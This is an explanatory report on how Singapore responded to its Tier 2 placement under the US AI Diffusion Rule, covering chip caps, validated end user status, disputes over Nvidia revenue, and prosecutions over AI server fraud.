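# Singapore's response to its Tier 2 classification under the US AI Diffusion Rule

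## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and what did Tier 2 mean for Singapore?

In January 2025, the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced artificial-intelligence chips most countries could buy. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Singapore was in the middle group, commonly called Tier 2, whose members could buy the chips only in limited quantities or with special approval from Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The limits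 therefore never bound anyone, but Singapore's government and companies had to plan around them for four months.

### Chips, licences and China

These chips perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. AI developers need them both to train a model and to run it for users. Training means feeding the model data and adjusting its numerical parameters, or weights, until its outputs improve. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of chips working together for months, so a limit on chips also limits who can build such models.

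An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods to a particular buyer abroad. *Part 748* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, which covers applications, allows only a person in the United States to apply to export goods from there, but a foreign company may apply to re-export them from one country to another. BIS also claims authority over chips made abroad if their makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. It waives the licence requirement for some shipments in advance through a "licence exception". For others, it announces how it is likely to decide, so applicants can expect approval under a "presumption of approval" and refusal under a "presumption of denial".

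American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when BIS required a licence to ship them to China. It had concluded that military and intelligence services would use advanced AI for planning, logistics, autonomous weapons and surveillance. A year later it extended the controls to other countries of concern, and to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies operated. Singapore was on none of these country lists, so an ordinary Singaporean buyer needed no licence.

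In January 2025 BIS extended the requirement to the whole world, partly to prevent diversion, which is the sending of controlled goods to a user or country that the rules forbid. It cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. BIS was also concerned about scale. Its earlier controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from dangerous users, and it now wanted the very large clusters that train the most advanced models to be located only where the risk of diversion or misuse was low. A country could therefore face a cap even if no one had accused it of letting chips reach China.

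### The three groups

BIS defined the groups through lists in its regulations, and lawyers, journalists and analysts called them "tiers". Tier 1 consisted of 18 favoured US partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there could go on buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, for which BIS kept its existing strict rules. Everywhere else was in Tier 2. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes how mixed this group was, with India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland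 in the same tier as Yemen.

BIS gave two criteria for the 18 favoured countries. The government must have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country must have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Neither criterion is very exact. BIS did not grade the countries it left out, so Singapore could not tell from the rule whether it had failed on diversion, strategic alignment or both. CSIS supposed that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement mirrored its own, and that it saw countries in Southeast Asia as diversion risks. That is plausible, but it is an inference from which countries were on the list.

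Sources differ on how many countries were in Tier 2. Singapore's ministers said about 150, while press reports said about 120, as did Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, an entry in a database of digital regulation. A count based on UN membership supports the ministers' figure. Of the UN's 193 members, 152 remain after excluding the United States, 17 of the favoured 18 (Taiwan is not a member) and 23 states under arms embargo. The 23 are the 22 that the law firm Perkins Coie lists in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, plus Burma, which CSIS includes. The lower figure came without a list of countries, so it is unclear which thirty or so it omits.

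### How chips could still reach Singapore

BIS wrote its limits in units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is, roughly, its speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* gives the example of Nvidia's H200, which performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

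Nvidia's H100, the industry's usual yardstick, also scores 15,832, so dividing any limit in the rule by that number gives its size in "H100-equivalents". The worldwide licence requirement covered chips that scored 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips with high performance for their area. BIS left out chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so gaming cards remained largely exempt.

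**Small orders.** A licence exception let any one buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to pass the certificate to BIS. The seller also had to sell directly to the buyer, without a distributor. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But the rule did not limit the number of buyers in a country, and these chips did not count towards the national cap. Thirty Singaporean buyers at the limit would together have received more chips in one year than the national cap allowed in three.

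**The country cap.** For larger orders without special status, the seller needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country's licensed total reached 790,000,000 TPP, and after that it would refuse:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,899 H100s

CSIS calculates 49,901; the difference is due to rounding. The allowance covered the three years from 2025 to 2027 combined. If Singapore had used it up in 2025, it would have had to wait for BIS to set an allocation for later years. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the allowance, and chips stopped counting if they broke down or their owners sold or moved them elsewhere. To stop companies from reserving a share they might never use, BIS required a purchase order with each licence application and generally limited licences to one year.

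CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion and provide more than double the computing power behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But the cap was set in units of performance, so it allowed fewer chips with each new generation. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 13,200 of its GB300s. Assuming that performance kept doubling every 1.9 years, it estimated that the equivalent number of 2027 chips would be about 6,400.

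The cap, which CSIS described as shrinking, would have allowed fewer chips as they became faster, but the same total computing power. A Singaporean operator with 13,200 GB300s would have had the same computing power, by this measure, as one with 50,000 H100s. Singapore's position would have fallen relative to the United States and Tier 1, where companies could keep adding faster chips without any national ceiling.

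BIS could raise a country's allocation by up to 100 per cent, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 99,800 H100s, if its government assured Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests. The regulation's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty on the day of publication.

**National validated end users.** A validated end user, or VEU, is a company that BIS has vetted and approved in advance, so that sellers can ship to it without a licence for each order. "National" status was open to data-centre companies based in Tier 2, and it applied to one country at a time. Each approved company had its own allowance, which rose every quarter in 2025 and 2026:

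| Period | Limit per company in one country (TPP) | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These are running totals of installed chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set them about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Even so, by 2027 a single approved company in Singapore could have held more than six times the ordinary cap for the entire country. Several companies could hold the status at once, and their chips did not count against the country's allocation, according to the BIS guidance page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

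In return, applicants had to accept a good deal of US supervision. An applicant had to show that it had no ties to the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries and did not depend on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from Chinese companies. It had to meet US government security standards, report its chips twice a year, disclose its customers and let BIS officials review its records on site. It also had to explain how it could prove that the chips were still in the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. CSIS expected the restriction on Chinese equipment to be the costly requirement, since many Tier 2 countries had built such equipment into their networks.

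It is unclear whether a company could do all this without its government. One passage of the rule says the US government "may" seek assurances from the company's government before approving a national VEU. Another makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility, and allows BIS to revoke a company's status if either government ends the arrangement. On the stricter reading, a Singaporean operator would have needed an arrangement between Singapore and the United States as well as adequate security of its own.

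Companies based in the United States or a Tier 1 country could apply to become "universal validated end users", a status that let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 under a single approval. An American cloud company with this status had to keep in the United States at least 50 per cent of all the AI computing power that it and its affiliates owned. It could place no more than 25 per cent of that total outside the United States and Tier 1 countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country.

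If such a company owned the equivalent of one million H100s, it could install up to 70,000 in Singapore, 40 per cent more than the ordinary country cap, and a second company of the same size could do the same. Because the limit was a percentage, it would also grow with the company's fleet, while the country cap was fixed until the end of 2027. Tier 2 status therefore constrained who owned the computing power in Singapore much more than it constrained the amount. Singapore's ministers later looked to both VEU programmes as the way round the cap.

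### What the chips could be used for

The rule also restricted how companies could use the chips they obtained. BIS began to control the weights of the most advanced AI models, except those whose developers publish the weights. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A VEU could not train such a model in a Tier 2 country without separate permission from BIS, nor could it rent out computing power for that purpose to a company based in one. An American cloud company could use a cluster in Singapore to run a finished model for customers and to do a limited amount of further training on one, but the original training had to take place elsewhere.

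The licence exception for chip buyers in Tier 1 countries applied only to companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were in Tier 1 or the United States. A Singaporean company therefore could not avoid its Tier 2 classification simply by building in Japan or Australia.

BIS also let private companies outside Tier 3 receive controlled chips without a licence if they were developing, manufacturing or warehousing them before shipment to a permitted customer. This was of some use to Singapore as a trading and logistics centre. These chips did not count towards the country cap either, but companies had to record what entered and left each facility.

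### The timetable

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and it took effect the same day. It appeared in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. It was an "interim final rule", meaning that BIS put it into force before inviting comments. The public had until 15 May to respond, and BIS received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

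Companies had until that same date, 15 May, to comply with most of the new requirements. Chips already on their way by then could still arrive under the old terms until 16 June. BIS gave VEUs until 15 January 2026 to meet the heaviest security obligations, which covered data-centre protection, cybersecurity and staff vetting. But the count against each country's cap had already begun in January 2025, so a government that hoped for better terms had reason to approach Washington well before May.

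## Why were US officials watching Nvidia sales through Singapore, and what did Singapore reply?

BIS did not explain why it had left Singapore out of Tier 1, but other American statements from the same month show that officials and members of Congress suspected Chinese companies of obtaining advanced technology through firms in Singapore. They often pointed out that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, had billed 22 per cent of a quarter's revenue to customers there. Singapore replied that almost none of those chips had arrived in the country. Both claims can be true, and neither shows whether some of the chips ended up in China.

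### What Washington suspected

On 15 January 2025, the day the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the *Federal Register*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was adding two Singaporean companies, Sophgo Technologies Pte. Ltd. and PowerAir Pte. Ltd., to its Entity List, along with 14 companies in China (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). The list names organisations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting against American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers would need a licence to send any of the 16 companies anything under BIS's jurisdiction, and BIS would presume that applications should be denied.

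BIS gave the same reasons for listing all 16: they had supported the development of advanced chips that further China's weapons and surveillance programmes, they supplied Chinese public security bodies, and they might divert goods to Huawei, a Chinese technology company already on the list. In its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), BIS linked the 16 to Beijing's effort to produce its own advanced chips. The listings were therefore not about Nvidia processors passing through Singapore. A committee of officials, not a court, decided on them, and BIS gave no separate facts about either Singaporean company.

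Nvidia's sales became an issue later that month because of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose new model led some commentators to doubt that American export controls were working. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that DeepSeek had evaded the controls and promised a "very strong" response, according to *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, a Bloomberg report in the Bangkok Post. Bloomberg also reported that US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through third parties in Singapore.

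On 29 January, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the national security adviser, Michael Waltz, asking for "strict licensing requirements" on countries like Singapore unless those countries were willing to stop goods from passing through them to China. Their letter cited the 22 per cent figure and noted that, according to Nvidia, most of the shipments had gone to users outside Singapore.

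The letter did not accuse any Singaporean company of supplying DeepSeek. It attributed DeepSeek's progress largely to two Nvidia chips, the H800, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the American controls, and the H20, which was still outside them. DeepSeek could have bought either chip without smuggling while it was uncontrolled, and the letter's first request was that Washington consider restricting the H20. In April the committee published a report on DeepSeek. Its announcement, *Moolenaar Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), highlighted press reports that the company used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them export-controlled. Even if correct, those reports do not establish that the chips came through Singapore.

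### Bills, shipments and diversion

A company can receive its bill in Singapore for chips that go directly from a factory to a data centre in the United States. In transshipment, the goods physically pass through Singapore on their way to another country. Both arrangements can be legal, and they amount to diversion only if the chips end up somewhere forbidden.

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) drew the first of these distinctions on 1 February 2025, in its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips*. MTI accepted the 22 per cent figure but quoted Nvidia's regulatory filing, in which the company stated that most of the associated shipments went elsewhere and that "shipments to Singapore were insignificant". Nvidia had explained that many customers used their Singapore offices to buy chips for products bound for the United States and other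 Western countries. MTI, which at this stage was relying mainly on Nvidia's account, also relayed the company's view that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any controlled products from Singapore.

On 18 February, Tan See Leng, the Second Minister for Trade and Industry, told Parliament that officials had checked the same quarter and found that goods physically shipped into Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's overall revenue. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), major enterprises and the Singapore government were using most of these products. This figure and the share billed to Singapore are both percentages of Nvidia's total revenue, so under 5 per cent of what Nvidia billed to Singapore arrived there.

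Tan gave no details of the checks, but Nvidia's figures are consistent with his. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*, Nvidia said shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 per cent of its revenue for the whole 2025 financial year.

One exchange in that debate confused the numbers. Jamus Lim, an opposition MP, said that Nvidia had booked $91 billion in the nine months to October 2024, with about $7 billion of it from Singapore, and that Singapore therefore accounted for around 20 per cent. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) records both the claim and the ministers' replies. But the division gives a much smaller share:

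7 ÷ 91 ≈ 7.7 per cent

Lim had probably compared one quarter's revenue from Singapore with three quarters' revenue from the world. If $7 billion was 22 per cent of a total, that total was about $32 billion:

7 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 32

That is roughly a third of $91 billion, as expected for a single quarter. Lim's 20 per cent was therefore about right for the quarter, but it was not a share of the nine-month total he cited.

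Even 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, about $320 million a quarter, would buy nearly 13,000 H100s at roughly $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's estimate. That is about a quarter of Singapore's three-year cap. The chip figure is an upper limit, because Tan said only that deliveries were below 1 per cent, and Nvidia sells other products too.

None of these figures shows where the other chips went. Nvidia's explanation is plausible, since large American and European companies do buy through Singapore, but a billing address does not show where a shipment went or whether the chips were later resold. The figures may also miss some of the trade, because they record where Nvidia billed its own customers, some of which build servers around its chips. If Nvidia billed a server maker in the United States, which then sold the server to a Singaporean company, the chips would presumably not count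 as Singapore revenue.

The House committee's leaders had good reason to ask about the 22 per cent figure, but it was weak evidence of transshipment, because chips shipped straight from the factory to another country never pass through Singapore. Singapore's customs officers therefore cannot inspect those chips, but the authorities can investigate the company that ordered them.

### What Singapore would and would not enforce

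The authorities can act against such a company only under Singapore's law, and breaking American export rules is not in itself an offence there. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act governs the export, transshipment, transit and brokering of sensitive goods. Tan told Parliament that its control list follows four multilateral regimes, through which governments agree on what to restrict: the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use technology, the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Singapore also enforces UN Security Council sanctions. A trader who moves listed goods without a permit or submits false documents can face criminal penalties.

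The United States had imposed its chip export controls unilaterally, and ministers said that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, argued that any of the world's roughly 200 countries could issue such measures, and Singapore could not be bound to enforce them all. He also argued that a small state depends on multilateral rules and has to say the same thing in Beijing and Washington.

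Ministers still expected companies in Singapore to take account of any foreign controls that applied to their business, and said they would not let companies use their association with Singapore to evade them. Singapore Customs would help foreign investigators where appropriate, as far as Singapore's law allowed. If a company used deception to get round a foreign control, the authorities could act against the deception itself.

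A foreign export rule can matter in a Singapore court even if it isn't part of Singapore's law. US rules require an American supplier to know who will use its servers, so the supplier asks the buyer. A buyer who lies to get the servers may be committing fraud under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison. This approach depends on someone having lied, so a company that openly broke an American rule, using goods that were not on Singapore's own control list, might commit no offence in Singapore.

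### The advisories of April and June 2025

On 4 April 2025, MTI and Singapore Customs set out this position in a circular to traders and the agents who file their customs declarations. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) told businesses to stay informed about other countries' controls on advanced chips and AI technology, but did not require them to obey American law. It warned of action against anyone who used fraud or dishonesty to evade controls that applied to them. It also encouraged companies to check their customers and end users, look for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, and take legal advice where necessary.

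On 8 April, Customs gave traders a more specific instruction in its updated guidance on permit applications. *Singapore Issues Advisory on Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and AI Technologies*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, explains that traders must declare the country where goods will end up, and should not simply copy the recipient's address from the invoice. This matters more than the general advice about foreign controls because a false declaration can be an offence under Singapore's own law.

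The Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) and Customs issued further advice in June. In MTI's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong later said that the April and June advisories covered unilateral controls on advanced chips and AI, and the importance of accurate export declarations. Customs also holds yearly seminars on export controls with its international partners.

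### The server fraud case

By the time of the April circular, Singapore had begun its first major prosecution over AI servers. On 26 February 2025, eight days after the debate in Parliament, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The officers were investigating 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese national.

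K Shanmugam, the Minister for Home Affairs and Law, described the case at a press conference on 3 March. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs* (2025), the American companies Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies based in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Investigators did not know whether the servers had stayed there. They believed the servers might contain Nvidia chips and that someone might have made false statements about the final destination. Shanmugam said the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, not a government request. He had asked both the United States and Malaysia for information because Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders".

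This was transshipment in the ordinary sense, since the servers physically passed through Singapore. At a hearing on 13 March, prosecutors linked the three men to servers allegedly worth more than $390 million, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*.

Li controlled a Singaporean company called Luxuriate Your Life. Police allege that he twice made fraudulent statements to Super Micro in late 2023, The Edge Singapore reported in July 2026. He allegedly presented himself as an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them to other businesses. To prove this kind of fraud, prosecutors have to show that he lied to obtain the servers, but not that any chip reached China.

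Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. On 1 July, the police announced further charges against all four people and the first charges against four companies (Singapore Police Force, *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges*, 2026). They had also seized or barred the disposal of more than S$56 million in assets.

The new charges included money laundering for Lim, Woon and Wei, and fraudulent trading for Li, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. They concerned false statements about who would use servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Alkhatib (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that Wei now faces 11 charges.

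On 13 November 2026, police announced charges against a fifth person and two more companies (Singapore Police Force, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged*, 2026). They were Shi Bingzhe, a company officer, and the companies Superphi and NJ Global Financial. This brought the total charged to five people and six companies. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that police allege the two companies obtained 917 servers from another Singaporean company, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025.

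These charges have not led to convictions, and in July 2026 Li had not yet indicated how he would plead. The evidence of a link to DeepSeek is weaker still. Tom's Hardware put the link in a headline, but the charges police have described are about lying to suppliers. When a reporter asked Shanmugam in March 2025 whether any of the chips had gone to DeepSeek, he said only that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that he did not want to speculate.

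### Megaspeed and Super Micro

The investigation that began in February 2025 also covered Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. Police suspected that companies had made false declarations in Singapore about server purchases. The servers had again gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then moved on to another country, contrary to the declarations. The Ministry of Home Affairs described the investigation on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

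American officials began their own inquiry in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). On 24 June 2025, BIS carried out a post-shipment verification, an on-site check of what has happened to exported goods, at Megaspeed in Singapore. The company took part voluntarily. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from this check, four months after its own police had started investigating.

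Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who was then Megaspeed's chief executive, was present at the check. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that she had committed an offence in connection with the suspected false declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reported that US officials also suspect Huang of spying for China, but Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

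The decision about Huang did not clear Megaspeed, which police were still investigating in November 2026 along with six other people. None of the six had been in Singapore since the investigation began. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the US Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation into possible export-control violations. US authorities also said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the month of the BIS check. Megaspeed said it welcomed appropriate scrutiny and was examining its own export practices, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

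Singapore partly blames the United States for the slow progress. Its police wanted information from Super Micro, which they say gave only limited cooperation. The police raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025, and from September they repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help. The ministry says Singapore had received little information or assistance by November 2026.

Super Micro says that it did cooperate, but Singapore disputes this (Prior, 2026, *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims*). It is hard to judge who is right without both sides' records, but the complaint points to a difficulty in Singapore's approach. To prove that a buyer deceived a supplier, investigators need to know what the buyer said and what the supplier understood, and much of that evidence may be in the United States. To prove a false declaration of destination,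 they also need records from the countries where the servers went.

The two governments discussed Megaspeed when Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, visited Washington on 12 and 13 November, and they agreed to keep talking (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). On 16 November the United States announced a new licence requirement for chip exports to Singapore and four other countries, aimed partly at companies like Megaspeed. Eight days later, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (The Star, 2026) reported that Singapore was working with Washington on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls.

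## How did Singapore answer the Tier 2 classification?

Singapore's ministers said that their aim under the Tier 2 classification was to secure enough computing power for companies in Singapore. They planned to do this mainly through validated end user (VEU) status, which kept a company's chips outside the national cap. They did not publicly protest against the classification, and they never said that they wanted Singapore to be in Tier 1. In April 2025, when the two countries were also discussing tariffs, the trade minister raised access to chips with the US Commerce Secretary.

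### The first official statement

The rule was reported in Singapore within a day. Siew (2025), in *US AI chip controls could force "neutral" countries like Singapore*, wrote on 14 January that the controls were sweeping and reached even countries with close military and trade ties to the United States. The earliest official statement found on the tier came five weeks later, on 18 February, when Tan See Leng answered questions in Parliament. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's 1 February statement about Nvidia's chips addressed the allegations about DeepSeek, not the classification.

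Tan was replying to MPs who had asked about American export controls in general, and he addressed the Tier 2 classification only near the end. He said that Singapore was one of around 150 countries in Tier 2 and that the new US administration had not settled the details of the rule. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, made the same two points, and both told Parliament that Singapore was "in good company".

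Their description made the rule sound more provisional than it was. Tan referred at one point to "draft rules", but the rule was already in force. Companies would have to start complying with most of it in May unless the Trump administration changed or withdrew it, and in February the administration had not said whether it would. Tan also told MPs that the comment period would end on 13 May, two days before the actual deadline.

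Tan also said that Washington had named no specific requirements for moving from Tier 2 to Tier 1. The complaint was fair, because BIS's two criteria were vague. But the rule also allowed BIS to double a country's cap while it remained in Tier 2, if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Neither minister mentioned this option in the debate, so it is unclear whether Singapore had considered it.

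Tan expected the American controls to have little effect on what Singapore could manufacture and export, because they covered a narrow group of advanced chips. Singapore's factories mostly produce "mature node" chips, which are made with older processes and go into appliances, cars and industrial equipment. Balakrishnan added that nobody in Singapore was making H100s. But the country did need to buy them, and Tan called access to computing power important for the government's National AI Strategy 2.0.

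Mark Lee, a nominated MP, asked whether Tier 2 status would make it harder to attract investment and high-end semiconductor research, or to become a centre for AI development. Tan replied with the government's plans for chips, talent and infrastructure, but did not estimate the classification's effects. Fulcrum's *Will Southeast Asian Countries Pass the US's Heightened Export Controls* said more directly that limited access to American chips might make it harder to build data centres in the region, including in Singapore and Malaysia. It also noted that every Southeast Asian country except Cambodia and Myanmar was in Tier 2. Singapore would therefore have been at a disadvantage mainly against places like Japan and Australia, and much less against its neighbours.

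### The plan to use VEU status

Tan said most of the industry demand for advanced chips in Singapore came from American "hyperscalers", companies that run very large networks of data centres, and named Meta, Amazon and Google. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's transcript, the government would work with them on applications for universal VEU status. It would also support local companies that needed a lot of computing power, which could apply for national VEU status.

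In his prepared reply Tan had gone further, saying the government would "ensure" that the hyperscalers could continue to operate in Singapore as universal VEUs. The government could not ensure this, because the companies had to apply to BIS and BIS would decide. Singapore could make itself an attractive and well-supervised place to put the chips, but an American company with universal status could still use its allowance elsewhere. The government might have had a more direct role for local applicants, because one passage of the rule made national status conditional on an arrangement between the two governments. Tan did not say whether Singapore was seeking such an arrangement.

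The plan was still sensible, because promotion to Tier 1 would have required a political decision in Washington on terms nobody had spelled out, while VEU status had published requirements and companies could apply for it straight away. The plan also matched how companies in Singapore obtained their computing power, if Tan was right about the hyperscalers. However, it could not lift the rule's limits on training the most advanced models, and *AI race heats up*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons, warned that companies renting out computing power for that purpose outside Tier 1 might face a prohibition.

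Officials were meanwhile consulting companies about how the rule would affect them, which Tan said would help the government choose support measures. The government had apparently not announced any by late April. WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025) reports only that the trade ministry would consider measures to preserve companies' access once the United States began to enforce the rule.

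### Jamus Lim's questions

Jamus Lim, the opposition MP who had raised Nvidia's revenue, had asked for more than this. Before the debate, he filed questions asking whether securing national VEU status and reclassification to Tier 1 was "a specific foreign policy objective", and which technical or regulatory improvements the Americans had set as conditions. He addressed them to the foreign ministry, but they were redirected to the trade ministry. In the debate, he also asked what the government would do to prevent a further downgrade.

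Asked about conditions, Tan said there were none. He recast the question about national VEU status to be about companies, because the government could not hold that status. He did not directly answer the question about Tier 1. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's text of his reply, the objective was "adequate access to AI compute" for local and international companies. This might mean that Singapore did not care which tier it was in as long as it got the chips, or that it wanted to move to Tier 1 but preferred not to say so.

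Singapore may have avoided publicly asking for Tier 1 status because the United States could have demanded something in return, most obviously that Singapore enforce American chip controls as its own law. Ministers had just told Parliament that Singapore had no obligation to do that. This explanation is an inference, and neither minister gave it as a reason.

Ministers also left the question about a downgrade unanswered, apart from general assurances that Singapore was engaging the United States. They could have pointed out that a formal downgrade was unlikely, because Tier 3 consisted only of Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. But Lim still had reason to worry about tighter restrictions. Three weeks earlier, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China had asked for strict licensing requirements on countries like Singapore, which Washington could impose without moving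 any country to Tier 3.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025) does explain one refusal. Balakrishnan would not discuss the exact number of chips or whether the limit "currently poses a constraint for us", because that could compromise Singapore's negotiating position on strategic goods. This makes sense as a negotiating tactic, since admitting that the cap was loose would have weakened the case for concessions, and admitting that it was tight would have shown Washington how badly Singapore needed them. But it also left MPs unable to judge how serious the problem was.

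He ended by claiming that Singapore has to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington", and that its export control policy applied to all trading partners. This was consistent with Singapore's legal position, because ministers declined to enforce any country's unilateral controls. But even-handedness between Washington and Beijing did little to support the case for promotion to Tier 1, because one criterion was alignment with American and allied interests.

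### How tight was the cap?

The figures that ministers did release allow a rough estimate. At CSIS's price of about $25,000 per H100, the cap was worth about $1.25 billion over three years. Tan said that deliveries to Singapore were below 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter he examined. For 2024 as a whole, The Diplomat's *Singapore’s Extra Large Order of Chips* (2025) put Nvidia's revenue from Singapore at almost $24 billion, or 18 per cent, which implies a total of about $133 billion. Applying the full 1 per cent to that year gives an upper estimate:

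$1.33 billion ÷ $25,000 = 53,200 H100s a year

53,200 × 3 years = 159,600 H100s

That is about three times the cap of 49,899, which Singapore would have used up before the end of the first year.

The calculation assumes that Tan's percentage for one quarter held all year, that deliveries stayed at the same level until the end of 2027, that they consisted entirely of controlled chips, and that all of them counted towards the cap. Since Nvidia also sells other products, the true number of chips was probably lower. At a third of 1 per cent, Singapore's purchases would have only slightly exceeded the cap.

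Other factors could make the estimate too low. Tan's figure may leave out chips that arrived inside other companies' servers. Newer chips also tend to offer more performance for the money, so the same spending would have used up the allowance faster.

The last assumption, that every chip counted, matters most. Balakrishnan told Parliament that hyperscalers were among the users of the chips delivered to Singapore. If BIS granted those companies universal VEU status, their purchases would drop out of the calculation:

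| Share of deliveries going to US companies with universal VEU status | H100s counted against the cap, 2025–2027 | Percentage of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 159,600 | 320 |
| 50 per cent | 79,800 | 160 |
| 75 per cent | 39,900 | 80 |
| 90 per cent | 15,960 | 32 |

Even if deliveries had reached their upper limit, the cap would have been large enough if the American companies took a little over two-thirds of the chips. Tan said only that they accounted for "most" of industry's demand, which could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent. Small orders and national VEU purchases would have left more room under the cap.

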